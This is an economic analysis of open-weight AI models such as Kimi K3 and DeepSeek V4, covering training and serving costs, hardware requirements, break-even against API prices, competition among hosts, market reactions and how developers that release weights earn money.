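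Inkling's pre-training took about a ninth of 10^26 operations. On this evidence, open-weight developers are much closer to Anthropic in the size of a typical final training run than in what they can spend on research to decide what goes into it. Other closed developers may use more computation per model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

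### What images add to the bill

For a company already planning to train a new model, including images from the start adds a moderate cost. Wu and colleagues estimated that keeping the text loss the same takes 4.7% to 16.9% more computation, which would add $0.7 million to $2.6 million to a $15 million text run. Their estimate comes from small models, so applying it to a run this large relies on their assumption that the percentage stays the same however low the target loss is.

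Mixed batches also slow training. At Moonshot AI's 90% efficiency for Kimi K2.5, training takes about 11% more chip time than it would on text alone. Together, the two effects add 16% to 30% to the cost, or $2.5 million to $4.6 million for the same run.

Long sequences require extra computation to compare positions in pairs, which the factor of six leaves out. Wu and colleagues trained with sequences of about 4,000 tokens and had to shrink large pictures to at most 1,536 tokens each. A picture at the maximum size for Kimi K3's encoder takes 16,384 tokens, so it wouldn't fit in such a sequence. Kimi K3 reduces the computation for long sequences by using the pairwise method in only 24 of its 93 layers.

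The images may be the largest extra cost, and developers publish almost nothing about it. Many pictures on the web have poor captions or none, so developers often use a model to write better ones. If a tenth of a 45-trillion-token run consists of image tokens, at 2,304 tokens per image, the run includes about 2 billion images. Having Kimi K3 describe each one in 200 tokens would cost about $19 million at Moonshot AI's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which is more than the cost of the training run in the first example.

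No developer would do it that way, because an open-weight model with 3 billion active parameters could write the same number of descriptions for about $400,000, even if the chips ran at a tenth of the speed assumed for training. The descriptions would be worse, but many would be good enough. Cheap descriptions are probably the most valuable thing that a developer training a natively multimodal model gets from other companies' open weights.

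### Who can take the shortcut

Native training gives up the option of starting from a finished language model. K2-Horizon's largest model, a text model with 23 billion active parameters, is a convenient example because its licence lets anyone add vision. Its developers spent less than 5 × 10^24 operations on it, or up to about $7 million at the speed and price in the first example. The newcomer pays none of that. It pays for the joint training:

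| Joint training on text and images | Operations | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 trillion tokens | 1.4 × 10^23 | $0.2 million |
| 15 trillion tokens, as for Kimi K2.5 | 2.1 × 10^24 | $2.9 million |

The newcomer also avoids most of the research behind the language model, which probably saves more than avoiding the final training run. It still has to work out how to add vision without damaging the model's text skills, but it can test ideas on a finished model in days.

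A developer that trains natively from random weights can't use a downloaded language model this way. It can start from another developer's vision encoder, as Tencent did for Youtu-VL 2.0, but this saves little. In Kimi K3, the encoder does only about 1.5% as much arithmetic per image as the language model. Published methods and training software help both kinds of developer. Open release therefore lowers the cost of adding vision to an existing language model much more than the cost of native training.

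Moonshot AI and Meta want their own new language models regardless of images, so the extra cost for them is the 16% to 30% premium, plus the data. A start-up that only wants a model to read invoices would pay tens of millions of dollars instead of a few hundred thousand, for what the experiments suggest is a modest gain from introducing images early.

### The machines that can hold Kimi K3

Serving Kimi K3 first requires enough memory to hold its weights, which take 1,561 gigabytes. Moonshot AI stored only the experts that the router chooses between at four bits per parameter and kept the rest at higher precision, according to a guide to running the model from Runpod, a company that rents out chips. Storing all 2.8 trillion parameters at four bits would take 1,400 gigabytes. Moonshot AI trained the model to work at four bits, so there is no larger original to compress. The smallest version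 Runpod mentions, at about one bit per parameter, still takes 594 gigabytes.

Published hardware advice ranges from one machine with eight chips to clusters of 64 chips or more, mainly because the amount of memory in an eight-chip machine can vary widely.

| Eight Nvidia chips | Total memory | Room left after loading the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 640 GB | Does not fit |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | Does not fit |
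| B200 | 1,536 GB | 25 GB short |
| B300 | 2,304 GB | 743 GB |

Kimi K3 can run on a single machine with B300 chips, as Runpod has done. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of the vLLM serving program, gives the same minimum, with eight of AMD's MI355X chips as an alternative. One B200 machine falls just short, so the model needs two. Older chips can also work in larger numbers, and the cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s.

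vLLM's developers nonetheless write that the model "can barely fit" on a B300 machine, because the weights aren't all that has to be in memory. For each open request, the machine stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In 69 of Kimi K3's layers, this record has a fixed size, but in the other 24 it grows with every token. Runpod's setup had room for 16 requests at once and a context of 128,000 tokens, an eighth of what the model can handle.

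One machine is plenty for testing or for a small team. Runpod reports that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for production, while Nvidia's recipes for Moonshot AI's model use 16, 32 or 48, depending on the chip. The extra chips are for serving many people quickly, and the model can still run on one machine.

### When running the model beats paying by the token

Runpod rents eight B300s for $71.92 an hour. A machine that stays on all month, for 730 hours, costs about $52,500.

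Willison found that most hosts charged the same as Moonshot AI when the weights came out in July, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The average depends on the mix. With four input tokens for every output token, which suits work on long documents and code, it is (4 × $3 + $15) ÷ 5 = $5.40 per million. The break-even volume is then:

$52,500 ÷ $5.40 per million ≈ 9.7 billion tokens a month

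At about 10,000 tokens per request, the break-even is roughly 950,000 requests a month, or 22 a minute around the clock. With equal amounts of input and output, the average price rises to $9 and the break-even falls to 5.8 billion tokens. With twenty input tokens per output token, the break-even rises to 14.7 billion. A discount on repeated input, which many APIs offer, would raise it further.

Suppose a company uses the model only to read scanned pages, and each page takes 2,304 image tokens and 500 output tokens, including the reasoning Kimi K3 always produces before an answer. Each page costs about 1.4 cents through the API, so the machine has to process 3.6 million pages a month to pay for itself.

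The machine also has to be fast enough to handle the volume. At $71.92 an hour, it must process 13.3 million tokens every hour it is on, or about 3,700 a second. With 16 requests at a time, it would have to generate about 46 output tokens a second for each request without a break, while also reading about 3,000 input tokens a second. vLLM's developers measured 111 output tokens a second for a single user on eight similar chips, and the speed per user falls as more requests share the chips. So 3,700 tokens a second may be possible, but it leaves little or no spare capacity.

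Switching the machine off at night lowers the monthly bill and therefore the volume needed to break even, but the machine still has to process 3,700 tokens for every second it is on. If the company leaves the machine running but uses it only a quarter of the time, it has to process about 15,000 tokens a second during the busy hours.

### Why the same chips can be cheap or expensive

The cost of running these models depends more on how many requests share the chips than on almost anything else. To produce the next token, a chip has to read weights from memory, and it can use one read for many requests at once. A mixture of experts reduces this sharing, because different requests need different experts. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so 56 requests, each waiting for one token, give the average expert only one token to process. Using the chips efficiently takes hundreds of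 simultaneous requests or more.

Lambda, another cloud company, measured a total of 1,492 tokens a second on 16 B200s handling 32 requests at a time, with the same four-to-one mix. At that rate, a month of continuous use comes to 3.9 billion tokens, which would cost about $21,000 through the API. To match that price, each B200 would have to rent for $1.81 an hour, less than the $2 Hyperstack charges for the older H100.

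At the other end, vLLM's developers report more than 2,000 tokens a second per chip on large systems of GB300s, which are close relatives of the B300. They don't say whether this figure includes input tokens. The table below is based on the assumptions that it does, that a GB300 costs as much as Runpod's B300, and, generously, that Lambda's B200s cost the same as H100s. The last three columns give the cost per million tokens, compared with $5.40 through the API.

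| Set-up | Rent per chip-hour | Tokens per second per chip | Always busy | Busy half the time | Busy a quarter of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 B200s with 32 requests | $2.00 | 93 | $5.96 | $11.92 | $23.84 |
| One B300 machine at its break-even speed | $8.99 | 463 | $5.40 | $10.80 | $21.60 |
| Large GB300 system | $8.99 | 2,000 | $1.25 | $2.50 | $4.99 |

Sixty-four chips would cost about $420,000 a month and break even with the API at 78 billion tokens, eight times the volume for one machine. If they reached the speed in the last row, that would be only 23% of what they could process, so they could be idle for most of the month and still cost less than the API. The larger system is much easier to justify, provided the company has the traffic.

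Older chips do badly even when they have enough memory. In a test posted on Moonshot AI's download page for the model, a user got 147 output tokens a second from 16 H200s with 54 requests. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $60 per million output tokens, four times the API price. The H200 can't calculate directly with four-bit weights, so it must unpack them first. Throughput was still rising at 54 requests, and better settings would probably have helped, though hardly enough to close the fourfold gap.

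Software can also change the result. In one method, a small model predicts the next several tokens, and Kimi K3 checks them all at once and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. In vLLM's tests, this raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. The method worked best on predictable text. Kimi K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per step for code and similar tasks, compared with 2.6 for creative writing. A busy system gains less because its chips have less spare capacity for checking predictions.

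None of these figures include the cost of the engineers who keep the system running. Even Runpod, which makes money renting out whole machines, recommends paying by the token for most workloads with steady but moderate traffic. A company may still want its own machine to keep its data on site or to change the model's weights. But hosting Kimi K3 saves money only if the company has about as much traffic as a small inference provider.

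## How released weights change the price of use

Few customers have enough traffic to run a model like Kimi K3 themselves, so most buy tokens from a host. When a model's weights are public, customers can get the same model from the host's rivals.

### Why hosts undercut each other

Suppose a host sells Kimi K3 at Moonshot AI's original price, which averages $5.40 per million tokens when there are four input tokens for every output token. The host runs a large system that is busy half the time, at a cost of $2.50 per million tokens. A second host with the same machines can charge $5 and take its customers, and the first can respond by charging $4.50. The cuts should stop near $2.50, because below that neither host can pay for its chips in the long run. A price at that level contributes nothing to the cost of training the model.

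Open-weight models put indirect pressure on closed developers' prices. If an open-weight model is good enough for a customer's task, the customer has a reason to switch, and the closed developer has to cut its price, offer something better or lose the business. The pressure is weak on tasks that no open-weight model does well.

Undercutting another seller's price requires a licence that allows resale, spare chip capacity, and customers who can switch easily. A host that already sells everything its chips can produce gains nothing from a lower price. A small discount also won't attract a customer who would need weeks of testing to change hosts.

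OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to dozens of hosts through a single API, makes switching unusually easy, so its price lists are a good place to look for competition, though they may show more of it than exists elsewhere. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found 16 hosts there for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had five sellers, but they all charged the same price.

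*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that, weighted by use, a host's price for an open-weight model had a 10.5% chance of changing in any given week, compared with 0.9% for a closed model.

They also found large price differences between hosts of the same open-weight model. Differences in speed explain part of this. About 14% of hosts generated tokens more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model, and faster hosts tended to charge more.

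### Two price lists

Kimi K3's first hosts mostly matched Moonshot AI's own prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. By late November, OpenRouter's page for the model, *MoonshotAI*, showed 28 listings from 19 hosts, and only ten listings still had those prices. Output prices ranged from $9.50 to $22.50, and some of the most expensive listings were sold as faster versions.

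Most of the undercutting was on the price of input tokens. Nine listings were priced below $0.50 per million and together handled 59% of the traffic, while the ten at the original price handled 34%.

The price difference is smaller than it looks because customers often resend the same input, such as a long document or a program an AI agent is editing. Hosts at the original price charge only $0.30 for repeated input. The table compares the original price with two cheaper listings for two kinds of job. The first has four input tokens per output token and no repetition. The second has twenty input tokens per output token, 90% of them repeated.

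| Kimi K3 listing | New input | Repeated input | Output | Average, no repetition | Average, mostly repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original price | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $5.40 | $1.26 |
| Most-used listing | $0.276 | $0.13 | $9.60 | $2.14 | $0.59 |
| Lowest input price | $0.153 | $0.152 | $16.00 | $3.32 | $0.91 |

(All prices are per million tokens.)

Four months after release, a customer could pay less than half the original price to use the same weights. Prices were still changing, and two OpenRouter listings had cut their output price from $15.75 to $15 within a few days.

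DeepSeek's V4 Pro is a useful comparison because DeepSeek places no special conditions on hosts. The Chinese company released the first version in April under the standard MIT licence (Willison, 2026) and also published the weights of an August update, presumably on the same terms. In late November, OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* showed 17 hosts and 21 standard listings for the update. Six of them charged DeepSeek's own peak-time price of $1.32 for input and $3.96 for output.

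Excluding temporary discounts, the lowest output price was $1.74, less than half of DeepSeek's peak price but only 12% below its off-peak price of $1.98. The most-used listing was also the fastest. Its output price was $5, higher than DeepSeek's, but its price for new input was only $0.25.

### The revenue clause or scarce chips

Most of Kimi K3's early hosts charged the same price, possibly because of the revenue clause in its licence, which requires large hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot AI. An agreement could fix the price or raise the host's costs. If Moonshot AI took a share s of the host's income, a host with a serving cost of c would have to charge at least c ÷ (1 − s) to break even. With a 20% share, a cost of $2.50 would mean a minimum price of $3.13. But a revenue share would explain higher prices better than identical ones, and hosts below the revenue threshold could have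 undercut the others from the first day.

There is better evidence that chips were scarce. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Only the newest machines could run the model efficiently, so other hosts probably had little spare capacity either.

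Copying the developer's price is also an easy choice for a host that has just installed a model and doesn't yet know what it costs to run. Hosts seem to do this without any clause, since about 29% of V4 Pro listings matched the developer's peak price exactly, compared with 36% for Kimi K3.

Kimi K3's licence stayed the same between July and November, while most of the traffic moved to cheaper listings. This is evidence against the licence clause being the main reason launch prices were uniform. It doesn't prove that chips were the reason, because Moonshot AI released the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro during that period, which may have reduced demand for the older model. The clause may still raise prices somewhat, but testing that would require knowing what hosts pay Moonshot AI, and those terms are private.

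Hosts appear to have had plenty of room to cut prices. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* puts chip rental at $0.12 to $0.18 per million tokens of combined input and output, for a coding agent that gives each user 50 tokens a second. This is about a tenth of the lowest earlier estimate of serving costs, because the test assumes much lower rents and about twice the speed per chip. Coding agents also repeat much of their input, which saves computation.

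The rental cost is $0.12 to $0.18 on chips that are always busy. The $1.26 average price for a job with mostly repeated input is seven to ten times as high. That average is a fairer comparison than the $15 output price, which applies to only a small part of the tokens, though the test may have used a different mix. If the chips are busy only a quarter of the time, the rental cost rises to between $0.48 and $0.72, and the most-used listing, at $0.59, may be close to what it costs to serve.

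### DeepSeek raises its prices

Prices for open-weight models can also go up. On 13 August 2026, DeepSeek announced new prices for its V4 models, to take effect three days later. The table gives the output prices that Rai (2026) reported in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, along with those for the model DeepSeek released in September.

| DeepSeek model | Output before 16 August | Off-peak, after | Peak, after |
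| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V4 Flash | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| V4 Pro | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |
| V4.1 Flash (from September) | | $0.60 | $1.20 |

Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) reported increases of up to twelvefold. The largest increase must apply to some kind of input, since output prices rose less than fivefold. DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate resources more reasonably and move flexible work to quieter hours. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reported that Tencent Cloud had already raised its API prices twice that year and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) three times.

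DeepSeek could raise its prices even though anyone could host its models, probably because it had been charging less than other hosts could match. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423* shows at least eight listings for the April version of V4 Pro with output prices between $1.91 and $3.90, two to four times DeepSeek's old price. Some of those hosts may have raised their prices after August. But if they charged similar prices before then, DeepSeek's customers had no cheaper alternative until its price reached theirs. The new peak price of $3.96 is just above the top of that range. In that case, competition among hosts would have limited the increase without preventing it.

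DeepSeek cut its prices again on 10 September with V4.1 Flash, a more efficient model that DeepSeek (2026) said let it serve more users at lower cost. The off-peak price in dollars (Yotta Labs, 2026) is still more than twice what V4 Flash cost in July. Some other hosts charge less than this and some charge more. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a price list from the software vendor Merge, shows hosts charging from $0.42 to $1.20 for output, and the higher figure is the same as DeepSeek's peak price.

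### How fast prices have fallen

The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen sharply over several years, though estimates of how fast vary widely. Mozilla tracks the list price of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and finds that it fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. Demirer and colleagues also tracked the cheapest models at GPT-4's level, but found a thousandfold fall in two years, or about 32-fold a year. The two measure slightly different things, since Mozilla blends input and output prices while Demirer and colleagues use the input price and a composite test score. Mozilla's period also starts in late 2022, before GPT-4 came out, so its starting price may belong to a weaker model. These estimates support little more than the conclusion that prices fell several-fold a year.

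The average price customers pay per token hasn't fallen nearly as fast, because they keep moving to better models. According to Demirer and colleagues, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025, and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens.

The cost of a finished job also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Kimi K3 used about 130 million output tokens on the tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, about twice the median for other models. Taboga (2026) reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that running the whole set cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of 29%, although Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much. The closed Grok 4.5, which was slightly less capable, cost only $640.

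### How much of the fall comes from open release

Better training methods, serving software and chips would lower prices even if every model were closed. Closed developers regularly release cheaper models. By Taboga's figures, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for its reasoning model o1-preview in January 2025 and $30 for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Grok 4.5 cost $6, less than half Kimi K3's price.

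These lower prices could be a response to open-weight competition, to competition among closed developers, or to lower costs. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and that Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If open-weight models push closed prices down, the effect shows up mainly in the price and quality of the next model, where it is hard to separate from technical progress.

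Comparing open and closed prices also doesn't show whether releasing weights lowers prices. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same test score, after allowing for some other differences. Nagle and Yue found the same percentage by comparing average prices weighted by use, which were $0.23 per million input tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. They attribute the gap mainly to competition among hosts. But neither study had data on what the models cost to serve, and many open-weight models are smaller or more efficient. In Nagle and Yue's data, models with more hosts had lower prices, but the correlation was only −0.23, and a small, cheap model may attract more hosts because it is easy to run.

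A study of the effect of release would have to compare prices after the release with what they would have been had the weights stayed private. It could start with the interval between a model's launch on its developer's API and the release of its weights, which was eleven days for Kimi K3 and about three weeks for Mistral Large 4. A researcher could record prices before and after the release and compare them with the prices of closed models of similar quality over the same days.

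Data for measuring how a weight release affects prices would need to include discounts, repeated input and the number of tokens per task, because list prices miss much of what customers pay. They would also need to include chip rents and the hosts' private agreements. Even then, the effect could look too small, because rivals usually know the release date in advance and may cut their prices before it. Kimi K3's price mostly stayed at $3 and $15 on the day of release, but this does not show that releasing the weights had no effect.

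The effect on closed models can be measured by comparing those that a new open-weight model has matched with those still ahead of it. If open release lowers closed models' prices, the matched models should become cheaper relative to the others. A researcher would need many such cases, since a single one could coincide with a new chip or a price war. The comparison would still miss some of the effect, because published weights and methods help closed developers lower their own costs, so some apparently independent technical progress may come from open release.

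### What the stock market made of two releases

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared how investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. R1 was a reasoning model that cost $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60. Kimi K3 was about as capable as leading closed models, and its price was closer to theirs.

Taboga measured how much share prices changed from the close on 24 January to the close on 27 January 2025, and from 15 to 17 July 2026.

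| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | not available | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount after each release, but different companies lost the most. Taboga argues that DeepSeek R1 made investors doubt how many chips AI would need, whereas Kimi K3 added a credible supplier at an existing price. That hurt Z.ai and MiniMax, which sell similar models and little else. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open-weight models but have large businesses around them, and their shares barely moved. Taboga concludes that open weights move profits from one part of the industry to another rather than eliminating them.

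The pattern fits this explanation, but the method cannot establish it. Taboga reports raw changes in share prices, whereas an ordinary event study subtracts the change expected from the movement of the whole market. Both periods also overlapped with an earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were reassessing chip companies while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. Taboga acknowledges all this and calls the figures descriptive.

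A more important limitation here is that neither period isolates the effect of released weights. Moonshot AI did not release Kimi K3's weights until 27 July, ten days after the second period ended. Investors were reacting to a strong new model and a promise of weights, and Z.ai's shares might have fallen just as far if Moonshot AI had announced a closed model at the same price. DeepSeek released R1's weights before the first period, but low prices and reports of cheap training came at the same time.

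### An estimate of $24.8 billion in missed savings

Nagle and Yue asked how much customers could save by using existing open-weight models. They collected price and usage data on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and matched them with test scores. Open-weight models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science, but accounted for only about 20% of tokens and 4% of spending. After adjusting for price and test scores, open-weight models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones.

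For each closed model in each week from June to August, they checked whether an open-weight model had both a higher score and a lower price. Where one did, they moved all of the closed model's use to it and calculated:

saving = tokens used × (closed price − open price)

When several open-weight models qualified, choosing the highest-scoring one cut total spending on OpenRouter by 57.4%, choosing the best value by 70.6%, and choosing the cheapest by 80.0%. Applying the middle figure to an estimate of $35.1 billion for the whole market in 2025 gives a saving of $24.8 billion. Using other estimates of the market's size and the other two percentages gives a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

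The headline figure depends on several strong assumptions:

- **Price and test scores are all that matters.** In practice, customers also pay for reliability, support, privacy and not having to rebuild their software. Nagle and Yue recognise this and describe the result as the value that customers implicitly place on such things.
- **OpenRouter is typical of the market.** It handles about 1% of it or less. Nagle and Yue argue that its users are unusually willing to try open-weight models, which would make their estimate too low.
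- **The market grew very fast.** The $35.1 billion comes from an estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of the year. If the second half had only matched the first, the same calculation would give about $12 billion.
- **Prices and token counts stay the same after the switch.** A sudden move of most of the market to open-weight models would strain the hosts' chips, and DeepSeek's price rise suggests what could follow. A model that needs twice as many tokens for a task would also save less than its price implies.

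They also estimated what users of open-weight models would have paid if those models had not existed and they had bought the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality. The estimate was 1.0% to 3.5% of total spending, or $350 million to $1.23 billion across the market. This is a better measure of what open release directly saved customers in 2025, although it assumes that closed prices would have been no higher without open competition. The amount is small partly because closed developers also sold cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. For the same reason, customers could have saved some of the $24.8 billion by switching to a cheaper closed model.

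Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026 but only 23% in a week of July, even though their volume nearly tripled. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. DeepSeek raised its prices a month after that report, but its customers could take the same model to another host. Anthropic's customers could also switch hosts, but they would still pay Anthropic's price.

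## How developers that release weights earn money

Competition among hosts pushes the price of a released model towards the cost of serving it, so the developer has to pay for training with income that this competition doesn't erode. Releasing the weights raises the developer's profit if the gains from related business, licence fees and a better reputation exceed the profit lost on sales that go to other hosts.

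Suppose a developer could sell 10 trillion tokens a month of a closed model at $5.40 per million, with serving costs of $2.50 per million. If it releases the weights, total use triples to 30 trillion tokens, but the price falls to $4 and the developer sells only 6 trillion of them itself.

| Per month | Kept closed | Released, hosts pay nothing | Released, hosts pay 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
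| Developer's own sales | 10 trillion tokens | 6 trillion | 6 trillion |
| Profit on those sales | $29.0 million | $9.0 million | $9.0 million |
| Licence income | none | none | $28.8 million |
| Total | $29.0 million | $9.0 million | $37.8 million |

Without licence income, the developer loses more than two thirds of its profit even though total use of the model triples. With a 30% share, it earns more than it would have by staying closed, and the hosts keep $2.80 per million tokens, slightly more than their costs. But if total use had only doubled, the developer would have earned $25.8 million, less than it would have by staying closed.

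### Attention and other companies' chips

Moonshot AI began releasing weights because its first Kimi model, which was closed, attracted little interest, according to the newsletter Interconnected. It therefore had few sales to lose. The company's overseas revenue rose almost fourfold after Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, according to a letter from the founder to employees reported by SiliconANGLE (2026).

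Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, passed $100 million after the company released Kimi K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). The figure reached $200 million in April 2026 and $300 million in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026).

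Open release probably helped, but these figures can't show how much. The models also improved quickly, and CnTechPost credits part of the demand to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that many people in China ran on Kimi's API.

A shortage of chips also makes release cheaper for the developer, because when its own machines are full, it couldn't have made the sales that go to other hosts. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that releasing weights unlocks computing capacity that other companies have paid for. In the example above, a developer with only enough chips for 6 trillion tokens would earn $17.4 million a month by staying closed, so release with a 30% share would more than double its profit.

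Moonshot AI seems to have been in this position. It ran out of capacity within days of announcing Kimi K3, and TMTPost's *Kimi 半年三次道歉* reports three apologies from Kimi in half a year, the latest over how fast subscribers were using up their allowances. A company with idle chips would have much less reason to send customers elsewhere.

### Selling access before releasing the weights

Moonshot AI sold Kimi K3 for 11 days, from 16 to 27 July, before anyone else could host it. At June's rate of $300 million a year, the whole company would have taken in about $9 million over those 11 days, before serving costs. By comparison, K3's final training run would have cost about $39 million if it used as many tokens as Inkling's. Demand was higher after the launch, but Moonshot couldn't have taken full advantage of it because it had already stopped accepting new subscribers.

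The interval between a model's launch and the release of its weights is worth more to a developer that releases models often. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale 99 days after K3, again before the weights were available (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Customers who always want the newest Kimi model therefore have to buy from Moonshot AI for a short period after each launch. Some presumably stay, because changing hosts takes work and Moonshot AI is likely to have the next model first.

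Waiting longer before releasing the weights would bring in more money but give competitors time to release something better. Lambert noted that in October, Reflection and Mistral had published test scores for their new models but had not yet released the weights when Meta released those of a stronger model.

### A share of the hosts' revenue

Other companies could host earlier Kimi models and keep all the revenue. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, added Kimi K2.5 in February 2026, along with models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba (*Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). Microsoft sold Kimi K2.6 at $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, which averages $1.56 per million tokens with four input tokens for every output token. Under the K2.6 licence, large sellers only had to display the model's name.

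Moonshot AI wanted up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting its K3 model. Outlook Business, citing Reuters, reported in August that the talks were at an early stage and that Moonshot AI had offered similar terms to other major customers. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, said in July that it had signed a revenue-sharing agreement but didn't disclose the terms.

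The talks with the three American companies were still going on in early September, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). None of the four companies appears to have announced a deal since.

American customers could buy K3 anyway. Databricks hosts it on its own service in the United States. Microsoft's cloud customers have been able to get it through the inference provider Fireworks since 30 July (TechNode, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry*, 2026). Both hosts presumably needed an agreement with Moonshot AI, though the terms aren't public. A direct deal is therefore less urgent for Microsoft, which can offer the model without negotiating with a Chinese company itself.

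At K3's original average price of $5.40 per million tokens, a 30% share is worth $1.62. Moonshot AI would make $2.90 by serving the same tokens itself at a cost of $2.50, but it needs no chips to collect the $1.62. Price competition reduces both amounts. At $2.14, the average price of OpenRouter's most-used listing in November, the share would be $0.64.

Hosts would have to sell about $130 million of Kimi K3 for a 30% share of sales to cover a $39 million training run. But if the developer split its computing between final runs and research as Epoch AI found OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai did, a $39 million run would mean $170 million to $400 million of research computing. Hosts would have to sell between $580 million and $1.35 billion of the model to cover that. The three big clouds could conceivably sell that much, but a handful of smaller hosts probably couldn't.

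As of August, Moonshot AI and the US clouds had not settled how to audit token counts or who could access customer data. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* points out that the host counts the tokens it owes money on, so Moonshot AI would need a way to audit the count. Customers will also want to know whether a Chinese developer can see their prompts before they send a cloud anything confidential.

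The contract also creates a legal risk that the download alone may not. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who argues that US courts might treat downloading weights as an exempt transfer of information. A revenue-sharing contract, however, is a business transaction, so the US government could block it under existing powers over dealings with foreign adversaries, or by putting Moonshot AI on a sanctions list.

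The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had already suggested blacklisting Moonshot AI over allegations, which it denies, that it used Anthropic's technology and acquired Nvidia chips illegally. On 24 November, the Commerce Department expanded its export blacklist to include a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to the data-centre operator Megaspeed, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The department did not add Moonshot AI.

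### Paid fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab releases Inkling's weights under Apache 2.0, so it can't charge other companies for hosting the model. Instead, it sells Tinker, a training service launched in October 2025 that lets customers fine-tune open-weight models on the company's machines. Customers supply the examples and decide how to score the model's answers, and Tinker runs the model and computes the gradients. The company charges by the token.

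Tinker launched with a method called LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. For a matrix of 7,168 by 7,168 numbers, the add-on can be two matrices of 7,168 by 32. Together they hold about 459,000 weights, less than 1% of the original 51 million. Many customers can therefore share one copy of a very large model, each with a separate add-on. This keeps the chips much busier than giving every customer a full copy would.

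Releasing Inkling brings customers to this business because a company may be more willing to invest in adapting a model that its supplier can't withdraw. But the Apache licence also lets competitors offer fine-tuning for Inkling, and customers can download what they have trained and run it elsewhere. Thinking Machines Lab therefore has to compete on better software and knowledge of its own model. It doesn't publish Tinker's revenue, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the service could pay for models of Inkling's size.

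### Chips and cloud services

Nvidia releases its own family of open-weight models, Nemotron, but makes most of its money from chips, so it benefits when any host runs any large model on its hardware. Competition between hosts also helps Nvidia. It lowers token prices, which reduces the margins of the hosts and the developer, but the hosts still have to pay for chips, their biggest expense. Lower prices also increase use, which raises demand for chips.

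A chip maker can benefit in this way without paying for training. When Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Huawei announced that two of its systems could run the model, TechNode reported. This gave customers another reason to buy Huawei's machines, although Moonshot AI had paid for the training. Nvidia's own releases make the most sense where other developers leave a gap, or where it wants models that run especially well on its chips.

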